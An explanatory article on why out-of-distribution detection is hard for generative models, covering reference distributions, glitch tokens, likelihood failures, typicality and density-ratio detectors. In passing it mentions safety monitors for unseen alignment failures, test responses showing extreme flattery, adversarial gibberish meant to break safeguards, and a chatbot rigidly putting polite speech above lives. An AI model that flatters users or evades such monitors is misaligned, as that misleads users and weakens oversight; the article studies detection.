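# Why out-of-distribution detection is hard for large generative models

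## What "out of distribution" means for a classifier and for a generative model

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing when a machine-learning system has received or produced something unlike its training data. Statisticians worked on a version of this problem long before neural networks. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) quote a 1969 definition of an outlier as a sample that appears "to deviate markedly" from the others in its group. They point out that applying this definition requires choosing a measure of deviation and deciding how much deviation is marked.

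Many machine learning methods rest on a closed-set assumption, which is that the data a system receives in use come from the same source as its training data. Researchers study out-of-distribution detection because this assumption often fails in practice. Much of their work has been on image classifiers, where the assumption and its failure are easy to picture. Both are harder to picture for large language models and image generators, because it is difficult to say what their training data leave out.

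### A dog classifier and a cat

Suppose a network has learned to name 120 breeds of dog from labelled photographs, and someone shows it a cat. The network computes one number per breed, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. There is no entry for "not a dog", so the breeds share all of the probability. The simplest OOD detector flags an image when the largest probability is low, so it catches the cat only if the probability is spread thinly across the breeds. This doesn't always happen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, explains that softmax probabilities only compare the known classes with each other. If the number for Pomeranian happens to be far above the rest, the network labels the cat a Pomeranian with, say, 99% confidence, and the detector doesn't flag it.

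A distribution is a rule for which photographs turn up and how often. Nobody can write down that rule for dog photographs, but the training set is a sample from it. The reference distribution is the data we compare an item with to decide whether it is familiar. Here it is clearly the dog photographs, so a new photograph of a poodle is in-distribution and the photograph of the cat is out of distribution.

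An OOD detector scores each item for unfamiliarity and flags those above a threshold. Suppose five dog photographs score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 70, and four cat photographs score 35, 60, 80 and 90. With the threshold at 50, the detector flags three of the four cats, a recall of 75%, and one of the five dogs, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 75 removes the false positive but lowers recall to 50%. To compare detectors without picking a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen cat scores higher than a randomly chosen dog. In this example, the cat scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

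A detector with a good AUROC can still be useless in practice, because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds and a deployed detector has to use a particular one. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would produce ten thousand false alarms daily. Many papers therefore fix one error rate and report the other. Recall figures are also not always directly comparable. In a benchmark for safety monitors, recall may mean the share of *harmful* conversations flagged, whether or not they are unfamiliar, rather than the share of unfamiliar inputs flagged.

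### New appearance and new content

Suppose a classifier is trained on daytime photographs of dogs. A poodle photographed at night and a cat both differ from the training data, but along two axes that *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats as independent. The poodle is an example of covariate shift, a change in features such as lighting or style while the categories stay the same. The cat is an example of semantic shift, in which an image belongs to a category that was not in the training data. In symbols, with X for the image and Y for its label, covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y | X), the rule from image to label; *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the same definitions. A good classifier should still label the poodle correctly, but according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), it should make no prediction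 for the cat. The vocabulary is not quite settled (Zhao uses "semantic shift" for a change in a hidden nuisance factor, instruction or mechanism), so "new appearance" and "new content" are safer terms for covariate and semantic shift.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that detectors meant to catch new content relied mostly on changes in appearance. They did well when the test images came from a very different dataset, where both content and appearance had changed, and much worse when familiar classes appeared in an unfamiliar style. A simple model of low-level image statistics detected changes in appearance almost perfectly. A high benchmark score therefore did not show that a detector was responding to the new category.

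### What would be the cat for a language model?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and learns to predict the next token from a very large corpus. It has no list of classes that an input could fall outside. A common argument in online discussions of AI safety is that this makes it unclear what would count as an OOD input. A user cannot normally type a token that is missing from the vocabulary. The criterion also can't be that the model has never seen the string, because it can respond sensibly to new strings. For example, if a user describes an imaginary object that is pink, round, noisy, corrugated and made of glass, and asks what happens when someone drops it, the model replies that it will probably break.

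GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^94 different strings of twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but nearly every sensible paragraph is new too. If "OOD" meant "never seen", it would apply to almost all ordinary use and wouldn't distinguish unusual inputs from ordinary ones. A word repeated 1,700 times does seem intuitively OOD, as does a string of gibberish that an attacker has optimised to break the model's safeguards, but it is hard to judge intuitively whether a piece of ordinary prose is OOD.

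One option is to call an input OOD only when it is unusual *and* the model handles it unreasonably. The standard example is a contrived moral dilemma in which an otherwise sensible chatbot puts a rule of polite speech above thousands of lives. This definition gives a clear test, but its drawbacks outweigh that benefit. Because failure is part of the definition, an OOD detector becomes a detector of mistakes, and researchers can no longer use the term to ask whether unfamiliar inputs cause mistakes.

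An item is out of distribution (OOD) only relative to a stated reference distribution. This makes the term hard to apply to language models, because there are several reference distributions to choose from.

### Four reference distributions

The most obvious candidate is the pretraining text, the very large corpus used in the first stage of training, but it is also the hardest to use. Zhao describes it as a weighted mixture of many sources, usually too opaque for anyone to say exactly what it covers. A model may therefore look robust only because a benchmark resembles something in the corpus. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, relies on a statistical estimate of how far its images overlap with the training data of open models. It concludes with 95% confidence that at least 90% of those models have an overlap of no more than 5%. For closed models, the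 evidence of low overlap has to be indirect.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoid the difficulty by controlling the training data. They trained a 25-million-parameter network from scratch on simple synthetic stories that they expected to contain no typos. A misspelled word is therefore clearly OOD for that network, though this is only a toy model.

The second candidate is the data from post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These data include examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) use them as the reference in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They acknowledge that the pretraining corpus may well contain the kinds of misconduct they test for, but argue that models learn which behaviour is benign mainly from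 post-training, so a failure missing from that data is new in the sense that matters for safety. Because commercial safety data are vast, they trained their own monitors on a restricted set of 85,164 labelled conversations and a larger collection of general instructions, and kept seven kinds of failure out of it. They then used a language model to check a sample of the training conversations for the excluded properties. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of them, and the researchers attributed most of those matches to errors by the model.

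A company that runs an assistant for one purpose may care about neither corpus and instead use the usual traffic of that deployment as its reference. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) defines the task as deciding whether a request falls inside an agent's set scope. It separates far-OOD requests, which differ in both style and subject, from near-OOD requests, which look like normal traffic but have a different intent, and finds the near cases substantially harder. This reference is easy to know because an operator can inspect its own logs, but it is narrow and changes whenever customers' requests change.

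Finally, one can compare a text with the model's own outputs. This is the only one of the four references that anyone with access to the model can sample in any quantity. The outputs depend on the prompt, however, so the comparison must specify how the model is prompted.

The choice decides the answer. Consider a polite request, in Swahili, for help with a phone bill:

| Reference distribution | Is the request familiar? |
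|---|---|
| Pretraining text from much of the web | Very likely, since the web contains plenty of Swahili |
| English-language safety-training conversations | No |
| Traffic at a phone company's help desk in Tanzania | Yes, entirely routine |
| Traffic at a phone company's help desk in Norway | No |
| What the model writes when given no topic | Probably rare |

The request is the same in every row. Feng and colleagues created this case by machine-translating 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, and one of their detectors flagged nearly all of them. The detector was right that these conversations were outside its reference distribution.

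### Glitch tokens, a rare clean case

For single tokens, the question about pretraining text has a nearly clean answer. A separate program, the tokenizer, fixes the vocabulary before the model is trained. The usual method repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces of text into longer ones, choosing the merges from its own smaller dataset. If a string is common in that dataset but almost absent from the model's training text, the vocabulary will include a token that hardly ever appears in training. These under-trained or "glitch" tokens can trigger invented or garbled output. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front.

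*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) finds these tokens from the model's weights. Each token has an embedding, a vector that represents it inside the network. In models with separate input and output embeddings, only weight decay, which shrinks weights, changes the input vector of an absent token. The vector therefore drifts towards zero or stays at its small starting value, so a very short vector is suspicious. In models that use the same vectors for input and output, training pushes the vectors of all absent tokens in a common direction, because none is ever the right next token. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens known to be unused and rank the rest by their cosine distance (a measure of angle) from that average. They then test the most suspicious 2% with prompts that would lead a model to repeat any normal token, and confirm a candidate if its probability never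 reaches 1%.

OLMo is an open model, so the method could be checked against actual token counts in its training data. The scores tracked token frequency across ten orders of magnitude. Testing only the top 2% of tokens found 175 of the 191 cases confirmed by testing all 49,575 tokens that suit such prompts.

Comparing models that share a tokenizer but have different training data comes close to a natural experiment. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer and weights come from the same dataset, had 10 confirmed glitch tokens. OLMo, which uses that tokenizer but was trained on different text, had 178. Similarly, GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer, but "SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed glitch token only in GPT-J. So even a single token is familiar or unfamiliar only relative to a model's training data.

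Later tools detect glitch tokens in other ways. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) uses their tendency to cluster in embedding space, and *GlitchProber* (2024) uses the abnormal activity they cause inside the network. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair for models whose weights stay fixed. These methods address only a small part of out-of-distribution detection. In most models, Land and Bartolo confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained, and an unfamiliar request will usually consist of well-trained tokens in an unusual arrangement.

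### What a model writes by default, what it can write, and what it does well

A generative model's default outputs are those it produces most often when the prompt barely specifies the content. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) collected them by giving sixteen open models short openers without a topic, such as "Actually,", and sampling 16,000 texts from each. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Meta's Llama models wrote most often about literature, but in only 9.1% of their texts.

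What a model produces by default depends on the setting. Kwon and Zou left out the markup that normally wraps a user's message in a chat service. When it was included, models often just asked what the user wanted to discuss. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models told to write about anything they wanted tended to use the same abstract keywords in their essays. When they also had a command line and web access, they turned to subjects like the Mandelbrot set and NASA missions.

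Reachable outputs are those a model can produce in response to some ordinary prompt, however rarely they appear by default. Without the restriction to ordinary prompts, every output would count as reachable, because a language model gives nearly every string some tiny probability, and a prompt can extract almost any text by including it and asking for a copy. Which prompts count as ordinary is partly a matter of judgement.

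The competence range is the set of inputs on which the model performs well. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its default texts, but Kwon and Zou remark that it is not necessarily worse than other models on law benchmarks. This is plausible but weakly supported, since they cite a benchmark paper from 2023, two years older than GPT-OSS. Even if GPT-OSS is worse at law, a model can perform well on subjects it rarely writes about by default.

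A model can also do poorly on familiar kinds of input. Suresh and colleagues put single-character typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos. Web text is full of typos, so in that sense the questions were familiar, although Suresh and colleagues call them OOD.

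### Three separate questions

Discussions of OOD detection for generative models tend to merge three questions: whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the output is new, and whether the output is harmful. The answers can easily differ. The question about the imaginary glass object was new, but the answer, that glass breaks, was commonplace. Three of the test sets that Feng and colleagues built pair the same kinds of prompts as those in training with responses quite unlike the training responses, such as extreme flattery. The Swahili request may be unfamiliar, but it is harmless. A phishing email that follows the pattern of many earlier ones is harmful even though it contains nothing new.

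The questions also need different evidence. Calling an input unfamiliar requires a reference distribution and a score, and the probability the model assigns to the input is only one possible score. An output can be new compared with the model's defaults, with everything the model can reach, or with what people have already written, so a claim of novelty has to specify which. Harm depends on the output's effects in the world, which can't be measured by its distance from a body of data.

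## Why a high probability does not show that an input is familiar

Unlike a classifier's softmax, a generative model assigns a likelihood to the input as a whole. This likelihood is a probability for text and, in many image models, a probability density (probability per unit of volume). The natural way to use it is to flag inputs with low likelihood. Christopher Bishop proposed this as a safeguard for neural networks in 1994. He suggested fitting a density to the training inputs and making no prediction where that density is low.

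### House numbers that outscored the training photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this method can fail completely. They used Glow, a normalizing flow, which is an invertible network that maps each image to a point in a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, so that the image's density can be calculated exactly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then computed its likelihoods for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Glow assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on.

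The scores below are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. A lower score means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Unseen images from the same dataset | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

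A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The house number's density is therefore about 10^994 times higher.

The same failure occurred with other models and datasets. Glow trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than the kind of images it was trained on. On the CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST pairs, the result also held for a variational autoencoder and for PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel much as a language model predicts tokens. Averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference. However, Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood. Images of a single flat colour received the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10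 model.

The flat images hint at the explanation. Suppose a model's density is a Gaussian hill. If two datasets are centred on the top of the hill, the one that is less spread out has the higher average log density, because more of it lies near the top. Nalisnick and colleagues generalized this by approximating the model's log density with a quadratic around the mean image, which they took to be the same for both datasets. The gap in average log-likelihood between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is then roughly

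½ Tr[ ∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR) ]

Here ∇² log p(x₀) is the curvature of the log density at the mean image x₀. This curvature is negative where the density falls in every direction. Each Σ is a covariance matrix, which measures how much a dataset varies, and Tr sums the diagonal of the product. SVHN varies less than CIFAR-10, so the difference between their covariances is negative, and multiplying it by a negative curvature gives a positive gap.

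For a restricted version of Glow, which stretches space by the same factor everywhere, the expression reduces to

(1/2σ²) · (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

The three numbers are how much CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, σ² is the variance of the Gaussian that the flow maps to, and the α terms depend on the network's weights. Squares cannot be negative, so the approximation predicts the wrong ranking whatever weights the network learns. The restricted model did rank the datasets wrongly, and reducing the contrast of images, which shrinks their variance, raised their likelihood, as the analysis predicts. The derivation is only a rough local approximation and doesn't cover the standard version of Glow, but it accounts for the direction of every result above.

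### Why the most probable outcome almost never occurs

The CIFAR-10 model assigns high likelihood to images of house numbers but never generated any, which still looks paradoxical. One explanation is that a very likely image can belong to a region that has almost no probability in total.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a probability of 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails has a probability of 0.9^90 × 0.1^10, which is smaller by a factor of 9^10, about 3.5 billion. But about 17 trillion sequences have ten tails, so exactly ten tails turn up in about 13% of runs, and between five and fifteen in about 94%. Someone who saw a hundred heads in a row would have good reason to suspect a different coin, even though that is the most probable sequence for the original coin.

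The same thing happens in a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image. The log density at a point x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. For a random sample, ‖x‖² is about 3,072, because it is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that average 1 each. The log density is therefore about 1,536 nats higher at the centre than at a typical sample (one nat is a factor of e, about 2.72, in density). Yet nearly every sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 units from the centre, because a thin shell at that distance has vastly more volume than the region near the centre.

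The typical set is the region where nearly all samples fall. Formally, it contains the items whose negative log-likelihood is within a small margin ε of its average, which is the entropy H of the distribution:

| −log p(x) − H | ≤ ε

The strict definition averages −log p over a sequence of items, but in high dimensions a single item already behaves like a long sequence.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this definition into a detector. They estimate H as the average negative log-likelihood of the training data, then compute the same average for a batch of new items, which may contain just one. To set ε, they repeatedly draw batches of the same size from held-out data and measure how far each batch's average is from the training average. The test flags a new batch if its average is further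 from the training average than those of 99% of the held-out batches. Unlike Bishop's rule, it flags unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones. It detected the out-of-distribution dataset in several of the pairs where raw likelihood had failed, but its success on the same pair varied drastically between generative models.

The test also has an obvious blind spot, which is any unfamiliar data whose likelihoods happen to match those of the training set. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, trace this to the fact that the test takes account of the entropy of the training data but not of the incoming data. If P is the training distribution and the model has learned it perfectly, the average log-likelihood of data from another distribution Q is

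−KL(Q‖P) − H(Q)

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly P describes data from Q and is zero when P and Q are the same. Only this term reflects unfamiliarity. H(Q) measures how varied the incoming data are, regardless of P, and simple data get a high likelihood because their H(Q) is small.

The coin example shows how entropy can outweigh divergence. Suppose P is the 90% coin and Q is a coin that always lands heads. For Q, the divergence is 0.15 bits per toss and the entropy is zero, so its average log-likelihood under P is −0.15. For P itself, the divergence is zero and the entropy is 0.47 bits, so the average is −0.47. Q therefore scores higher than P, even though the model matches P perfectly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem propose that house numbers score higher than CIFAR-10 photographs for the same reason. This is plausible, though they did not measure the two terms on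 real images, where entropy is very hard to estimate.

### The case that the models are simply wrong

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation. They argue that sampling from the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce an image of a house number. If so, the true density at such an image is zero, and a model that gives it a high density is wrong. On this view, Bishop's rule would work with a better model.

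The models never generate house numbers, even though they assign them higher likelihoods than photographs. Zhang and colleagues show with an example that an almost perfect model can make this mistake. Suppose the true distribution consists of a million equally likely photographs, and a model shifts one ten-thousandth of the total probability onto a hundred house numbers. Each house number is now slightly more likely than any photograph. But the model generates a house number only once in 10,000 samples, and its average log-likelihood on photographs falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8156. If the model shifted 1% of the probability instead, each house number would be about a hundred times as likely as any photograph. Good samples and a good average likelihood are therefore weak evidence that a model assigns low likelihoods in a small region that it should exclude.

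They also question why the typical set should define which inputs are familiar. In the coin example, replacing one ten-tails sequence in the typical set with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size and slightly raises its total probability, so small size and high probability can't be what makes the typical set the right choice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds that typicality depends on which feature one measures. The central point of the Gaussian is extremely atypical in its distance from the centre, but perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for nearly all samples. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 is typical in distance, which is exactly √3,072, but atypical in its average, which is far from zero.

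There is some direct evidence that models misestimate the probability of outliers. When Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, with a penalty that lowered the probability of outliers, the likelihood of ordinary images did not fall. So there are equally good models that don't make this error, but ordinary training doesn't produce them. The typicality test's successes are also consistent with misestimation, because if a model wrongly gives certain outliers very high likelihoods, a test that flags very high likelihoods will catch them whatever the reason for the error.

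The argument's weak point is its assumption that the two distributions don't overlap, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge can't be tested. The assumption is reasonable for house numbers and photographs of animals, but much less so for text, because a corpus drawn from the web probably contains a little of almost everything. A perfect model of such a corpus would give strange text a low but nonzero probability, and the coin example would apply again. Better estimation may therefore make likelihood work as a detector for some pairs of image datasets but not for language models.

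### No detector beats chance against every outlier

Zhang and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on the disagreement about house numbers. Suppose a detector sees one item at a time and must decide whether it came from P or from some other distribution. Even if the detector knows P exactly, there are always other distributions against which it does no better than guessing.

The proof relies on a detector reducing each item to one score, which many different items normally share. A different distribution Q can therefore produce each score exactly as often as P does, while changing which items with that score appear. At every threshold, the detector then flags the same share of items from Q as from P. Recall therefore equals the false positive rate, so the AUROC is 0.5.

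For example, suppose P is a standard Gaussian in two dimensions and the score is its log density, which depends only on distance from the centre. We then flip the sign of the second coordinate in every sample from P whose coordinates have opposite signs. All the points end up in two of the four quadrants, which would be obvious on a plot. But each point stays the same distance from the centre, so the scores are distributed exactly as before. The typicality test fails here too, because it uses only the log density.

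The proof constructs Q to defeat one particular score, so the theorem does not imply that detection fails on the outliers people meet in practice. A detector with a different score would catch this Q but miss some other distribution. No detector can therefore catch "anything out of distribution" without some restriction on what the outliers look like. A reference distribution is enough to define OOD, but a guarantee of detection also requires assumptions about the alternatives.

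### The same items in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that density also depends on how we choose to describe an item. This problem would remain even if a model had learned the density perfectly.

Suppose a factory cuts square tiles whose sides are equally likely to have any length between 0 and 1 metre. The probability density over side length is 1 for every tile. The density over area y is 1/(2√y), which is 5 for a tile with sides of 0.1 metres and about 0.56 for one with sides of 0.9 metres. Switching from length to area doesn't change the tiles or their chances of being cut, but the small tile now looks nine times as "likely" as the large one.

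The general rule is that an invertible change of description f divides the density at each point by the factor |∂f/∂x| by which f stretches space there:

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |∂f/∂x|

Probability doesn't change in this way. Any set of items keeps the same total probability under f, and an item that came from the training distribution still came from it. Le Lan and Dinh therefore propose that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector's result should not depend on the choice of description. Rules based on density violate this principle. Under weak conditions, some description makes the whole training distribution uniform. In one dimension, we can get this description by replacing each value with the share of the distribution below it. Every point then has density 1, so a density threshold cannot distinguish between points, and the typicality test passes them all. Other changes of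 description can reverse the original ranking.

Researchers have to choose how to describe the input, and they have trained networks on raw pixels, on JPEG data and on features from other networks. An image can have a low density under one description and a high density under another, even if both densities are perfect. Zhang and colleagues reply that a point with zero density keeps zero density under any change of description, so no such change can raise its density above that of the training data. This is correct, but it again assumes that the outliers lie entirely outside the training distribution.

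The argument applies to continuous data. A language model assigns probabilities to discrete strings, and relabelling the strings one for one leaves those probabilities unchanged. But a related problem affects text, because likelihood depends on how finely we distinguish items. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each breed of dog is a hundred times rarer than each breed of cat, so a model of the breeds gives every dog a far lower probability than any cat. That difference is irrelevant to someone who wants to detect aeroplanes. Similarly, a commonplace idea that people can phrase in thousands of ways has its probability split among all of them, so each phrasing can be less probable than a legal formula with only one wording.

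### A density is only half of the comparison

Li and colleagues trace these troubles to one source, which is that the likelihood answers a different question from the one a detector needs to answer. Anyone who wants to know whether x came from somewhere else wants p(OOD | x), the probability that it is an outlier given what it looks like. By Bayes' rule,

p(OOD | x) = p(OOD) · p(x | OOD) / p(x)

Since p(OOD) is the same for every x, the ranking of items depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x). A model of the training data supplies only the denominator. (Strictly, p(x) in Bayes' rule is the density of all incoming items, including outliers, but using the training density instead gives the same ranking.) The ratio also stays the same under a change of coordinates, because the stretching factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

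In their illustration, familiar data comes from N(0,1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers come from N(2,1), the same curve moved two units to the right. The ratio of the outlier density to the familiar density is e^(2x−2), which rises with x, so the best detector flags only large values of x. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns the same density to 3 and −3, so a detector that uses only this density can't distinguish them. But the ratio is about 55 at 3 and about 0.0003 at −3, which means that the first is probably an outlier and the second almost certainly isn't. Ranking by the ratio gives an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for ranking by the perfect model's density.

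A model that describes the familiar data less well can be better at detecting outliers. If we fit the familiar data with a Gaussian centred on −1 instead of 0, the model is wrong, but it gives 3 a much lower density than −3, and the AUROC rises to almost 0.92. Moving the centre further left brings the detector closer to the best possible one, even as the model describes the data less well. Zhang and colleagues produced a similar effect with images. They treated a trained Glow as the true distribution and celebrity faces as the outliers. A second Glow, trained only briefly on samples from the first, described those samples less well (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but detected the faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

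Zhang and colleagues find it so odd for a wrong model to outperform the right one that they count this against the idea that image datasets overlap. Li and colleagues expect this result because the score leaves out half of the ratio. The one-dimensional example supports Li and colleagues in principle, since the distributions there do overlap and the wrong model does outperform the perfect one. Whether the example describes a given pair of image datasets depends on the overlap between them, which nobody can observe.

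Their experiments with real images show that better density models are not reliably better detectors. They trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on celebrity faces and used CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The flows that assigned the lowest likelihoods to faces detected the outliers poorly. Detection improved as these likelihoods rose, but got worse again beyond a certain point. They also fitted a simpler density model to the internal features of an image classifier, and it detected outliers better the more they degraded its fit to the training data.

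Li and colleagues also tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. This is a newer type of image generator that learns to remove noise from images. They scored each image by the model's training loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. The score detected images from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, fairly well, but it failed badly on a collection of textures such as stripes. The model could often reconstruct noisy texture images accurately even though it had never trained on them. This fits the suspicion of Nalisnick and colleagues in 2018 that image models mostly learn low-level statistics, which carry over to pictures with different content. A test of one model and one score doesn't show that all diffusion models have this problem, but it does show that the problem isn't limited to older architectures.

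### Putting a second model in the ratio

The obvious remedy for not knowing p(x | OOD) is to use a second model in its place. When the outlier distribution is known exactly, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no score has a higher recall at the same false positive rate than the ratio of the two likelihoods. In practice the outlier distribution isn't known, and detectors differ mainly in what they use instead. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe systems that use a model trained on randomly perturbed training data, a model trained on millions of unrelated images, or an ordinary image compressor such as PNG. Using raw likelihood alone is a special case that amounts to assuming that outliers are spread evenly over all possible inputs.

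The ratio also corrects for the simplicity of images. If R is the second model's distribution, the average of log p(x) − log r(x) over data from Q is KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P), because the entropy H(Q) cancels. Images of house numbers are easy for both models to predict, so their simplicity no longer gives them a high score.

Language models come with a second model ready made. Developers often take a pretrained model, called the base model, and fine-tune it on a narrower collection such as legal documents. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, score a text by

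S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

Fine-tuning raises the probability of texts similar to those in the narrow collection, so familiar texts get lower ratios than unfamiliar ones. The reference distribution here is the fine-tuning data, and the base model represents everything else. The table gives AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The spam tests used a model fine-tuned only on legitimate messages.

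| Familiar texts | Outliers | Likelihood alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussion posts) | SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE (short pairs of statements) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| SNIPS (requests to a voice assistant) | Two held-out kinds of request | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | Requests outside its categories | 0.821 | 0.917 |
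| Enron email | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| SpamAssassin email | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| SMS messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

An AUROC of 0.008 means that likelihood alone ranked the pair wrongly more than 99% of the time. This happened mostly because newsgroup posts are much longer than single sentences from reviews, and each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one. Reversing the detector would have fixed this case but made it fail on full film reviews, where the usual direction worked moderately well.

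Researchers have also tried perplexity as a safety monitor. It averages over tokens, which removes the direct effect of length but not the effect of predictability. A text that repeats one word 1,700 times is easy to predict after the first few repetitions, so it can have a very low perplexity, just as a hundred heads in a row is the most probable sequence from a coin biased towards heads.

Using a base model in the numerator assumes that outliers are ordinary language from outside the narrow collection, and the SMS result shows what goes wrong when they aren't. Spam messages often contain misspellings meant to get past filters, so the base model also gives them low probability, and the ratio loses part of the signal that the likelihood alone provides. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the numerator on actual spam, the AUROC on SMS messages rose from 0.866 to 1.000. But this detector needs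 examples of spam in advance, which makes it close to an ordinary spam classifier.

The choice of text to score also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2 models specialized in mathematics and law on questions from other fields. For the mathematics model, the ratio computed on the question alone did much worse than chance on two of three outlier sets, with AUROCs of 0.21 and 0.13. They therefore had the model answer the question and scored the answer. For the mathematics model, the best version used the probability of the answer given the question and reached AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.99. For the law model, that version scored between 0.005 and 0.39, and the best version used the probability of the answer without the question, reaching between 0.89 and 0.99. The mathematics results contradict Zhang and colleagues' claim that this last version consistently beats the others. An operator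 without examples of the outliers could not have known which version to use.

The ratio is still the best of these methods when there is a narrow reference distribution and a broader model that plausibly covers the outliers, as there is for a company with a legal assistant. It is harder to apply when the developer of a general-purpose model wants to know what is unfamiliar relative to the whole pretraining corpus. The base model then becomes the denominator, and the numerator would have to be a model of whatever text that corpus leaves out.

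## Looking for unfamiliarity in a model's internal activations

A likelihood reduces everything a model has computed about an input to one number. To compute it, the network produces thousands of activations, which form a vector for each token or image. Inputs with similar content tend to have similar vectors, so a detector can compare a new input's vector with those of reference data and flag the input if its vector is far from them.

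### Distance that takes account of spread

The standard method starts by running the model on reference data and recording one activation vector h for each item, usually from one of the last layers. The next step is to compute the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far they spread in each direction. A new input then gets the squared Mahalanobis distance

d²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

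Finally, the operator picks a threshold, for example one that 95% of held-out reference items fall below, and flags anything above it.

Suppose a model has only two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The reference data form a narrow cloud along the diagonal, with a variance of 1.9 along it and 0.1 across it. The point (2, 2) is 2.83 units from the centre, and (1, −1) is only 1.41 units away. But the squared Mahalanobis distance is 8/1.9 ≈ 4.2 for (2, 2), which lies along the diagonal, and 2/0.1 = 20 for (1, −1), which lies across it. If the cloud is Gaussian, 5% of reference items exceed 5.99 and about 1 in 22,000 exceed 20. A detector with a threshold of 5.99 therefore passes (2, 2) and flags (1, −1), because the values 1 and −1 hardly ever occur together.

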